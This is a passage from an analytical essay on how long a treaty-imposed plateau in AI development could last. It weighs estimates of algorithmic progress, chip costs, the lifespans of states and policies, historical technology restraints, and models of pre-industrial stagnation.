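- Governments restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.

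These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a training run at the legal maximum would cost only about a million dollars, according to MIRI. The rule on chips helps enforce the rule on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year in 16-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, or twice that in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

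Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. As a precedent for a numerical limit, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. However, training with 10^24 FLOP produces a better model every year, while a 150-kiloton bomb is no more destructive than it was in 1974.

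The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades. Technical progress would weaken its limit on AI training, and would do the same to a limit meant to keep AI from transforming the world for centuries.

### Lowering the limit

Officials could respond by tightening the rules. The agreement lets its technical body propose lower thresholds and, in an emergency, impose them for 30 days. The United States and China must both agree to keep them in place after that.

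But they would soon be unable to lower the limit any further. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, Scher and colleagues point out, the largest cluster that people may run unmonitored must shrink at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would be below a single H100 after three years and about a fifteenth of one after five. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement rates an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so by then inspectors would have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. *The Closing Window* (2026) also predicts that limits on compute will become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

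Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different kind of AI might need far less compute from the start. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea."

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

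The figure of threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient over that period. Their estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. They also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

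In a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, Ho gave a new best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this guess includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Ho admitted that the guess might change from one day to the next. One of the studies behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also checked its statistical results directly by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute.

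The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new record for the least compute used to reach that level. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold when the lines were averaged with more weight on some levels, chosen by judgment. MIRI forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

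This estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody already has, which is easier than reaching a new one. They can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of its training compute, but somebody had to train the original first. On a plateau nobody would have transformative AI to distil, so 60-fold a year is probably much too fast a rate for estimating when a limit would fail.

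A second estimate of threefold a year does not confirm the first, because it concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of competition between companies, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, attributes most of this to distillation. It estimates that, apart from the transformer, the core methods of training have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

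Small experiments also give low figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a typical model design and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Measured together, the two raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that their models may have been too small to benefit from some of the improvements.

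### Which inventions mattered

A ban would keep models small, so it matters whether small models benefit less from technical progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain.

The researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as how it tracks word order or the procedure that adjusts its weights. They measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with published estimates for inventions the researchers had not tested, the total gain at this small scale was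 under 100-fold.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design they used to represent the period before transformers, at a range of sizes. In both, the error that a better model could remove shrinks as compute, C, grows:

transformer error = a × C^−0.093

LSTM error = b × C^−0.067

To match a transformer's error, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power of 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows about 2.4-fold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at one level of error and 29 times as much at a lower level. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency.

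The other invention whose benefit depended on scale was a better way to divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. Developers had been using too little text for the size of their models until researchers published the "Chinchilla" rule in 2022. By 2023 this correction gave another 3.7-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in total. These two changes make up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which the researchers used because gains multiply. All the smaller inventions together contributed a 2.6-fold gain. A modern transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate as one built to 2017 standards.

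Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from using two inventions at larger and larger scale. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2017 and made no further algorithmic improvements would still have increased their advantage over the LSTM each year by buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

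These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. Ho objects that the largest LSTM run used under 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the scale of the conclusions. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction produced totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the two large changes still accounted for most of the total. Ho also notes that the study did not test improvements in data or post-training. AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does, but still believes that both played an important part.

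### What freezing compute would do to research

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Existing inventions would stop becoming more valuable, because their advantage grows only with scale. New ones would be harder to recognise, because a method that is excellent at large scale can look ordinary in a small test. A shortage of chips or electricity that stopped compute from growing would have the same effects, so a plateau that began with such a technical limit could also last longer than past progress suggests.

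Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this reasoning to the MIRI treaty. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the transformer. Forethought concludes that a firm limit on compute would work better than MIRI assumes and that a ban on research would be less necessary. However, the treaty's limit is a million times higher than 10^18 FLOP, so without restrictions on research, scientists could test new ideas at a much larger scale than in this calculation.

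Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, presents evidence that points the other way in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper catalogues past innovations and calculates how many of them would have been possible under various limits on compute. The results suggest that such limits alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress." This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because researchers may need little compute to invent something but a great deal to get its full benefit.

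Dependence on scale could also make a single discovery more dangerous to a ban. If the curves that Gundlach and colleagues measured continued far enough, a transformer could match an LSTM trained on 10^28 FLOP with only about 6 × 10^23. That one invention would have cut the compute required more than 10,000-fold, to below the treaty's limit. This estimate extends the LSTM curve by 11 orders of magnitude, so the exact number is unreliable. But it shows why slow average progress is not enough to make a limit safe.

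### How long a fixed limit might last

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a transition would need a training run of 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. Sixteen H100s supply about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so they fall short by a factor of 40,000, or 4.6 orders of magnitude. If better methods divide the requirement by g each year, the time until a year's work on those chips is enough is

T = log₁₀(10^28 / 2.5 × 10^23) / log₁₀ g ≈ 4.6 / log₁₀ g

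If efficiency triples every year, the gap closes in about 10 years. If progress were ten times slower on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would rise by about 12 percent a year and the gap would close in about 96 years. That growth rate is close to the slowest consistent with Whitfill's criticism of the original estimate. For the limit to last 300 years, efficiency would have to rise by less than about 3.6 percent a year.

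The table shows how many years the limit would last if a transition needed more or less compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Transition needs 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Threefold | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 1.57-fold | 13 | 23 | 34 |
| About 12 percent | 55 | 96 | 138 |
| 1 percent | 600 | 1,100 | 1,500 |

How long a limit on AI training works depends much more on the rate of technical progress than on how much compute a dangerous AI needs. If progress cuts the compute needed threefold each year, starting from a requirement of 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^26, which is 10,000 times larger, would extend the limit by only about eight years. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would take and calls its choice of 10^24 a gamble. For a plateau lasting centuries, a wrong guess about the compute needed would do less harm than failing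 to slow research.

### Better chips

The treaty limits clusters by their processing power, not by the number of chips, so better chips would not increase the compute that people may use without monitoring, but would make it cheaper. Compute per dollar has risen by about 30 percent a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites. At that rate, the price of the processing power of 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to $1,000 in about 24 years. Inspectors would then have to monitor some household computers even if AI algorithms had not improved.

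A limit on spending would weaken sooner. In the illustration, cheaper hardware would close the gap in about 40 years even if algorithms did not improve. If algorithms also improved by 12 percent a year, the limit would last about 28 years, compared with 96 from algorithmic progress alone. If they improved threefold each year, it would last about 8 years instead of 10. A limit on the number of chips would weaken similarly as each chip became more powerful.

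This is why the treaty restricts research on chips as well as algorithms. The restrictions would affect much more than AI, because phones and ordinary computers depend on many of the same manufacturing advances.

### What a ban on research would have to achieve

The illustration allows a total gain of 40,000-fold, however long the ban lasts, which is less than twice the gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Six discoveries that each matched the transformer's estimated 7.2-fold saving in compute would exceed that limit. A ban would have to hold average progress, measured in logarithms, to about 3 percent of the threefold rate to last 300 years, and to about 2 percent to last 500 years.

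*Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that a law against publishing new AI algorithms would stop almost every company and all but about one person in a thousand. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the remaining 0.1 percent would need almost 10,000 years to close the gap. But a smaller research community may duplicate less work and concentrate on the best ideas. If progress were instead proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, they would need only about 300 years, or about 96 if the law deterred 99 percent of people rather than 99.9.

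Enforcement would be easier because few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so 0.1 percent would be at most a few dozen people. The number of researchers might fall if nobody trained successors.

However, that count leaves out AI. When MIRI's researchers drafted the treaty in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the development of superintelligence much. A ban that began now would leave people with models that help solve long-open problems in mathematics. It would have to control how people used those models as well as what they trained, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

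Without a ban on research, a limit on compute could last forever only if the remaining improvements were too small to close the gap. Some kinds of improvement have a ceiling. For example, engineers can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity. But Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible. Nobody knows whether those methods would cut the compute needed by more than 40,000-fold. Unless improvements have a ceiling below that, a ban would have to stop nearly all progress in AI methods for as long as the plateau lasted.

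## How long bans, policies and states have lasted

A ban that held AI back for centuries would have to outlast most of the governments that agreed to it. There has never been such a ban, but historians know roughly how long past states survived, and an economist has measured how long ordinary policies stay in force. People have also held back a few other technologies, mostly for decades.

### The lifespans of states

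In 2011 the researcher Samuel Arbesman examined 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted 220 years on average, and their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. In such a distribution the chance of ending is the same every year, here about 0.45 percent, so an old empire is no safer and no more fragile than a new one. The chance of lasting at least 300 years is

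e^(−300/220) ≈ 0.26

or 26 percent. In Arbesman's data, 10 of the 41 empires lasted that long, which is 24 percent. More than half ended within 150 years.

Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires. Their lifespans also fitted an exponential distribution, but the average was 298 years, which raises the chance of an empire lasting at least 300 years to 37 percent. The average depends partly on what counts as one empire. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's.

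*The vulnerability of aging states*, a study led by Marten Scheffer, found that premodern states' risk of ending rose steeply for the first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The study covered 324 states and used survival analysis, a method for studying how people's risk of death changes with age. A second database of 291 societies gave similar results, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

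These studies disagree about young states, but none found that states become safer with age. This counts against the idea that a regime can use its first few decades in power to make itself last for centuries, since past rulers had the same opportunity and on average it didn't help them. Individual states may even become more likely to fall as they age. Fragile states tend to fall first, which should lower the average risk among the survivors, but that risk did not decline.

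*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the database that supplied the 324 states. Some of the database's end dates mark the breakdown of a whole society, but others mark only a coup or a change of dynasty. A new dynasty may keep its predecessor's laws, so a ban could outlast the government that passed it. A ban could also end much sooner, because a stable government can repeal it.

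### How long policies stay in force

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 American state policies put to referendums since 1900, all with votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Luck plays a large part in votes that close, so the policies that barely passed should otherwise resemble those that barely failed. Any later difference between the two groups is therefore probably an effect of the vote.

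After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. Most of the rejected policies that eventually became law did so in the first few decades, and after that the gap between the groups changed little. If the policies that passed kept disappearing at the same average rate, about half would still be in force after 300 years. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the century of data and assumes that the state governments survive too.

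Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people lose interest once a vote is over, and few work to reverse the result. Policies that attracted more attention persisted less. A ban on AI would probably attract more attention and persist less, because companies and armies would always have something to gain from repealing it.

Persistence also seemed weaker where politicians could bargain over the details, as they can with taxes. Such proposals often failed at first and later passed in a milder form. A limit on compute is also easy to bargain over, because a government under pressure could raise it tenfold and still say it had kept the ban.

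### Several governments at once

A worldwide ban would probably need several governments to enforce it. If regimes last 220 years on average, each has a 0.26 chance of lasting 300 years. If the ban needed three such regimes to survive, and their risks were unrelated, its chance of lasting 300 years would be 0.26 cubed, or less than 2 percent. With Ciliberti's average of 298 years, it would be about 5 percent.

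The answer changes a great deal if the regimes share risks, or if one of them can enforce the ban alone.

| What the ban depends on | Chance that it lasts 300 years |
|---|---|
| One regime | 26% |
| Three regimes that must all survive, with unrelated risks | 1.7% |
| Three regimes that must all survive, with half of each one's risk coming from shared disasters | 6.5% |
| Three regimes that must all survive, with all of their risk coming from shared disasters | 26% |
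| Three regimes with unrelated risks, any one of which could enforce the ban alone | 59% |

A ban that depends on every regime surviving is more likely to last if regimes tend to fall together, in shared disasters such as a world war, because there are then fewer separate occasions on which the ban can fail. A common authority also improves the odds, since only one regime has to survive.

A world authority might also last longer than past empires because it would have no foreign enemies. Ciliberti suspects that large empires usually collapsed because of rare outside events, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. A world authority could not be invaded, though it could still face a climate crisis. Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, thinks that such events are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. If Kohler is right, having no foreign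 enemies would help a world authority less.

These figures also assume that a ban ends with the regime that enforces it. If half of all new regimes kept the ban they inherited, the chance of the ban lasting would rise from 26 to 51 percent for one country, and from 1.7 to 13 percent for three countries with unrelated risks.

### Technologies that people have held back

Governments and professions have restrained several technologies they could have developed or used. Their reasons differed, and so did how much anyone could gain by ignoring the restraints.

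| Technology | Kind of restraint | Who could defect | What a defector would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan, 1637 to 1853 | Licensed, and mostly unused against people | Regional lords | Possibly control of the country |
| Nuclear power since the 1970s | Banned in some countries, unprofitable in others | Any industrial country | Cleaner and perhaps cheaper electricity |
| Human cloning | Banned in many countries, with little demand anywhere | A skilled fertility laboratory | Very little |
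| Heritable gene editing | Banned in many countries, and still unsafe | A skilled fertility laboratory | Fame now, and perhaps large profits later |
| Biological weapons | Banned by treaty | Any state with a modern drug industry | A weapon that is hard to control |

#### Firearms in Japan

Japan's rejection of guns would be the most impressive case if the popular version were true. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in a 1979 book that Japan gave up the gun. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his account, Japanese weapons were arguably better than Europe's by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years, until the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived.

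Japanese historians reject this story. Enomoto's article *Giving Up the Gun* (2018), named after Perrin's book, collects their evidence. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the local warriors had 200. Villagers used their guns to hunt and to protect crops from boars and deer, and each village kept track of who had a licence.

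The Japanese mostly gave up shooting at each other. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, took over a country emerging from more than a century of civil war. In 1610 they threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other during protests. Enomoto notes that lords who broke it risked losing their legitimacy.

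Gunmaking did decline. The shoguns required official approval for orders, and the number of gunsmiths in Sakai, a major centre, fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715. Some historians think peace left little demand for new weapons. Alexander Astroth argues in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021) that the shoguns instead deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. Both explanations are compatible with villagers keeping and using old guns.

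Japan's shoguns controlled foreign trade and made the regional lords' wives and heirs live in the capital, in effect as hostages, to keep any lord from seizing the country with better weapons. The arrangement broke down after Perry's warships arrived in 1853. Some lords bought modern foreign rifles and helped overthrow the shogunate in 1868.

*A giant step back*, a 1979 review of Perrin in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubts that Japan, a closed, feudal country in a long period of peace, could prove that people can control technology. That seems right as a criticism of Perrin, but the same conditions make Japan relevant to an AI plateau. A single authority that controlled the country's borders held back military innovation for about two centuries, and it lost control when outsiders arrived with better weapons.

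#### Nuclear power

Most governments that restrained nuclear power did so without banning it. Italy was an exception. Its voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country later banned it. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times more expensive to build, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by the research group AI Impacts. Reactors had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. High costs then discouraged further orders.

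The slowdown also affected countries that never restricted nuclear power. Those still building reactors mostly use types that engineers designed before 1970.

Any industrial country could build nuclear reactors when others would not. France built many while Italy closed its own, but the reward was too modest to make France so rich or powerful that its neighbours had to copy it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year in value, along with thousands of lives. Much of the benefit would have been better public health, which no company could sell.

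The American pause turned out to be temporary. The first of the reactors that regulators approved in 2012 began operating in 2023.

A research taboo can end abruptly. Scientists had long avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, although AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth trillions of dollars a year. In 2006 one respected scientist, the editor of a major climate journal, broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than 20-fold. Opponents still prevented most outdoor experiments.

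#### Cloning and gene editing

Scottish researchers cloned a sheep in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Many countries prohibit human cloning, but weak demand probably matters as much as the law. A clone is a much younger twin who has to grow up like anyone else, so a country that secretly cloned its best scientists would wait decades for an uncertain benefit.

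At least one scientist has already broken the norm against heritable gene editing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. His work did not prompt many others to try it, partly because the technique was unsafe and the twins gained no obvious advantage.

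The present ban is only weak evidence of how people would behave if gene editing became safe and parents could use it to have healthier or cleverer children. Clinics in any permissive country could then charge high prices, and governments might worry about falling behind.

#### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. It already had nuclear weapons, and germs are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that releases them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union secretly violated it, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992.

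The Biological Weapons Convention survived two decades of Soviet cheating because the secret weapons programme, though dangerous, gave the country no decisive military advantage and did not force others to rearm. A secret AI project of similar size and duration might end a plateau in AI progress. It would need to succeed only once, and if the resulting system could do the work of human scientists, its owner would have strong reasons to use it.

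### Pauses and permanent ends

Progress in a technology often stops for years without any ban. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) reviews 11 measures of performance, from the efficiency of tractors to the length of bridges. It identifies 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. Two of these, both in particle accelerator energy, were slowdowns rather than complete stops.

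Progress resumed after 14 of the 18 plateaus. The bridge length record stood for 45 years from 1937, and the structure height record for 46 years from 1963, before builders surpassed both. The other four plateaus lasted until the end of the data. Three of those series stop around 1970, so they can't show whether progress resumed soon afterwards. The fourth is the greatest height people have reached, which had not increased for 53 years when AI Impacts published its review.

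Some plateaus may end because engineers switch to a new basic design. AI Impacts describes a theory in which small improvements accumulate until a design is as good as it can be, and progress then stalls until there is a different one. Lasers, for instance, made the brightest artificial light ten orders of magnitude brighter in 16 years, and the record then stood for 19 years. Other plateaus may reflect a lack of demand. Cheap fuel gave farmers little reason to want more efficient tractors, and few people would pay to send astronauts farther than the Moon.

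The review is therefore much better evidence that progress can pause for decades than that it can stop for good. However, AI Impacts found the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis. Its longest series covers 220 years, so the data could not reveal a 300-year plateau even if such plateaus were common.

### Which cases people remember

The modern cases of restraint have the same limitation, because the technologies are young. A ban with a 1 percent chance of ending each year has a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years but only about a 5 percent chance of lasting 300. A ban that has already lasted 50 years may well have a yearly risk that high.

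The choice of cases also favours restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint fails, because it leaves out the failures. The project's list of cases still to investigate includes airships and nuclear explosions for construction, which people may have abandoned mainly because better alternatives existed.

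The record may also be biased in the other direction by leaving out the most complete successes, since historians may never hear about a technology that a society rejected before anyone developed it. For states, the gaps probably make the average lifespan too high, because a small kingdom that fell after ten years is less likely to appear in a database than Rome.

### How far the cases apply to AI

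The best reason to think AI could be held back is the example of nuclear power. AI Impacts points out that regulators get blamed when they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit when they approve something useful. If the same were true of AI, regulators would tend to grow more cautious even if nobody planned a permanent ban. With fewer users, developers would have less revenue and practical experience, and both would slow development. But this matters less for AI than for reactors, because a laboratory can improve a model a great deal before selling it.

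AI is also easier to profit from. AI Impacts says its biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anyone could have profited from the value that was given up. A drug company that had tested its Covid vaccine faster by deliberately infecting volunteers might have saved many lives without earning much more. AI companies can charge for almost everything their models do, and armies can use AI without sharing the benefits with their rivals.

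The reward for defecting could be far larger than in any of the modern cases. The first countries to industrialise came to dominate much of the rest of the world, and transformative AI could give its first owners a similar advantage. Governments tolerated France's reactors and survived the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, but they could not be as calm about a rival's lead in transformative AI. The fear of falling behind would push even reluctant governments to defect.

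That fear depends on people believing that transformative AI is within reach. If a plateau began because AI had stopped improving, and a century of research had produced nothing better, few governments would risk a conflict to try again. A ban might then last a long time, but mostly because nobody was trying to break it. A new discovery could tempt governments again within a few years, and the ban would have to withstand pressure that the bans on cloning and biological weapons have never faced.

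## What earlier centuries of stagnation show

Before about 1800, living standards hardly rose for thousands of years. Then some countries industrialized, and average income per person worldwide has since grown about fourteen-fold (Galor, 2025, *Unified Growth Theory*). Economists disagree about whether the long stagnation was stable or was slowly building towards industrialization. If it was stable, an AI plateau might also last forever, but if it was building, a plateau could look flat for centuries and still be temporary.

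Technology improved during the stagnation, but people grew no richer. The usual explanation, from Thomas Malthus, is that better farming fed more children, and the larger population had to share the same land, so income per person fell back to where it started. Between the start of farming and the start of industry, world population grew about 400-fold while ordinary people stayed poor.

The Black Death reduced England's population and raised wages. From 1410 to 1510, the population was about a third below its trend and wages were more than 50 percent above their normal level, according to a 1998 draft of Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow*. But by the late eighteenth century, wages bought about as much as they had in 1264.

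Historians find this picture too simple. Mokyr and Voth (2009), in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, see little evidence that wages always returned to bare subsistence. Broadberry (2011) reports in *Recent developments in the theory of very long run growth* that income per person in Britain and Holland was already growing before the Industrial Revolution. Still, growth was very slow by modern standards, and most of the world had no lasting growth.

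### A technology that improves before anyone uses it

In Hansen and Prescott's 2002 model, people can make the same good on farms or in factories. Both need workers and equipment, but only farms need land, so factories can expand without running out of it. At first factories are so unproductive that nobody opens one, but factory methods keep improving anyway.

A factory is worth opening once it can make a unit of the good for less than the selling price, which the model sets at 1. If w is the wage, r the cost of renting equipment, θ the share of costs that goes on equipment, and A the productivity of factories, then

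cost per unit = (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1 − θ))^(1 − θ) / A

In Hansen and Prescott's model, wages and the return on capital stay the same while everyone farms, because population growth cancels every improvement in farming. Factory technology keeps improving, so the cost of making a unit of goods in a factory eventually falls below its price, and factories open. In the simulation, less than 1 percent of workers and equipment remain on farms three generations later. The change needs no special trigger, and Hansen and Prescott call it "inevitable" as long as productivity keeps growing.

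The wait depends on how far the cost has to fall and how quickly the technology improves. If a technology starts n times too costly and its productivity rises by a fraction g each year, it becomes worthwhile after

T = ln n / ln(1 + g)

years. For a technology that starts ten times too costly and improves by 0.5 percent a year, T is about 460. The table gives the wait in years for other cases.

| Yearly improvement | Starts 10 times too costly | Starts 100 times too costly |
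|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percent | 190 | 390 |
| 0.5 percent | 460 | 920 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| None | Never | Never |

Hansen and Prescott assumed that factory methods improve at a rate of about 1.2 percent, which they chose to match growth in rich countries after the Second World War. In their model, this improvement continues for generations before anyone builds a factory, and they don't explain what causes it. Mokyr and Voth object that the model's industrial revolution follows only from the assumed growth rates. They add that when growth did speed up, farming and industry improved at similar rates by some measures, whereas in the model industry improves much faster.

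The model shows that a transition must come if progress continues, which is also the condition in Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. People who disagree about plateaus are arguing over whether progress would continue, which the model can't establish.

Progress that never stops might still not be enough. Suppose a technology starts out ten times too expensive to adopt and improves by 0.5 percent a year for a century, with the rate halving each century after that. It would only ever become about 2.7 times cheaper, so nobody would adopt it.

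The methods AI would replace might improve too. In the model, population growth cancels such improvements, but in modern countries people no longer have more children as they get richer. If the old method became 0.4 percent cheaper each year and the new one 0.5 percent cheaper, a tenfold cost gap would take about 2,300 years to close.

Hansen and Prescott also leave out institutions that block new technology. They accept that government policy could affect "when (if ever)" an industrial revolution occurs.

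### How stagnation could end itself

Galor and Weil (2000), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, do explain where progress comes from. Their model has three main parts:

- A larger population has more ideas and spreads them faster, and educated people speed up progress further.
- Parents pay for education only when technology is changing so fast that children can't get by on what they learn from watching their parents.
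- While people are poor, better technology lets them raise more children.

Let g(e, L) be the rate of progress when people have education e and the population is L, and let ĝ be the rate above which parents start to educate their children. Stagnation can continue as long as progress without any education is no faster than this:

g(0, L) ≤ ĝ

When the population is small, technology advances far more slowly than ĝ, the rate above which education becomes worthwhile, and stagnation is the only possible outcome. As the population grows, a second outcome becomes possible, in which people are educated and technology advances quickly. But a society that starts out stagnant stays that way, because its technology is still advancing more slowly than ĝ.

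Eventually the population is so large that, even though nobody is educated, progress passes ĝ, the rate above which parents begin to educate their children. Education speeds up progress, which makes education more valuable still, and the economy can no longer settle into stagnation. Later, parents choose to have fewer children and educate them more, so population growth stops cancelling the gains and incomes keep rising.

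Until growth takes off, stagnation looks permanent. A plague or a good invention changes incomes for a while, and then they return to normal. Galor compares this to heating a kettle, in which the water looks calm until it boils. An AI plateau could end the same way, after research had slowly accumulated while daily life stayed the same.

Such a build-up can take more than a thousand years. Galor and Weil cite an estimate that world population grew by 0.064 percent a year between AD 1 and 1750. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 3,600 years. If growth starts at that rate and rises in proportion to the population, it takes about 1,400 years.

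However, slow progress leads to a takeoff only if people gain knowledge faster than they lose it. Galor and Weil assume that people always make some progress, even with no education. If people forgot old techniques as fast as they invented new ones, the population would stop growing and progress might never reach ĝ. On an AI plateau, a shrinking research community could even lose techniques faster than it invents them.

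### Whether large populations really led to industry

Mokyr and Voth point out that larger countries did not grow faster. Large countries should have industrialized first if more people meant faster progress. But Britain's population barely grew in the half-century before 1750, on the eve of its Industrial Revolution, and China's rose from 130 million in 1650 to 420 million in 1850 without an industrial revolution.

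The evidence on education also fits poorly with the idea that industry needed more educated workers. At times in the Middle Ages, skilled workers in Britain earned about twice as much as unskilled ones. Their advantage was smaller during the Industrial Revolution, when greater demand should have increased it. According to Broadberry, literacy among English men rose quickly in the seventeenth century but stopped rising during the Industrial Revolution. Galor replies that the demand for skill did increase, but that public education and other sources of skilled workers kept their wages down.

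Defenders can also say that the model describes the whole world, where ideas cross borders, so it doesn't predict which country will go first. Galor attributes differences in timing to institutions, culture, geography and trade. The link between population and technology has better support from regions that had no contact with each other. The economist Michael Kremer found that the larger of these regions ended up with denser populations, which suggests they had better technology. This is evidence that knowledge builds up faster among more people, but not that the build-up must lead to industry.

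The outcome of such models depends heavily on how strongly population affects progress. The economist Charles Jones built a similar model with a weaker effect and, as Broadberry explains, found that an industrial revolution happens only if institutions also change to give inventors a larger share of the benefits. Without that change, a society in Jones's model could keep growing in population and knowledge without ever industrializing.

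### The high-level equilibrium trap

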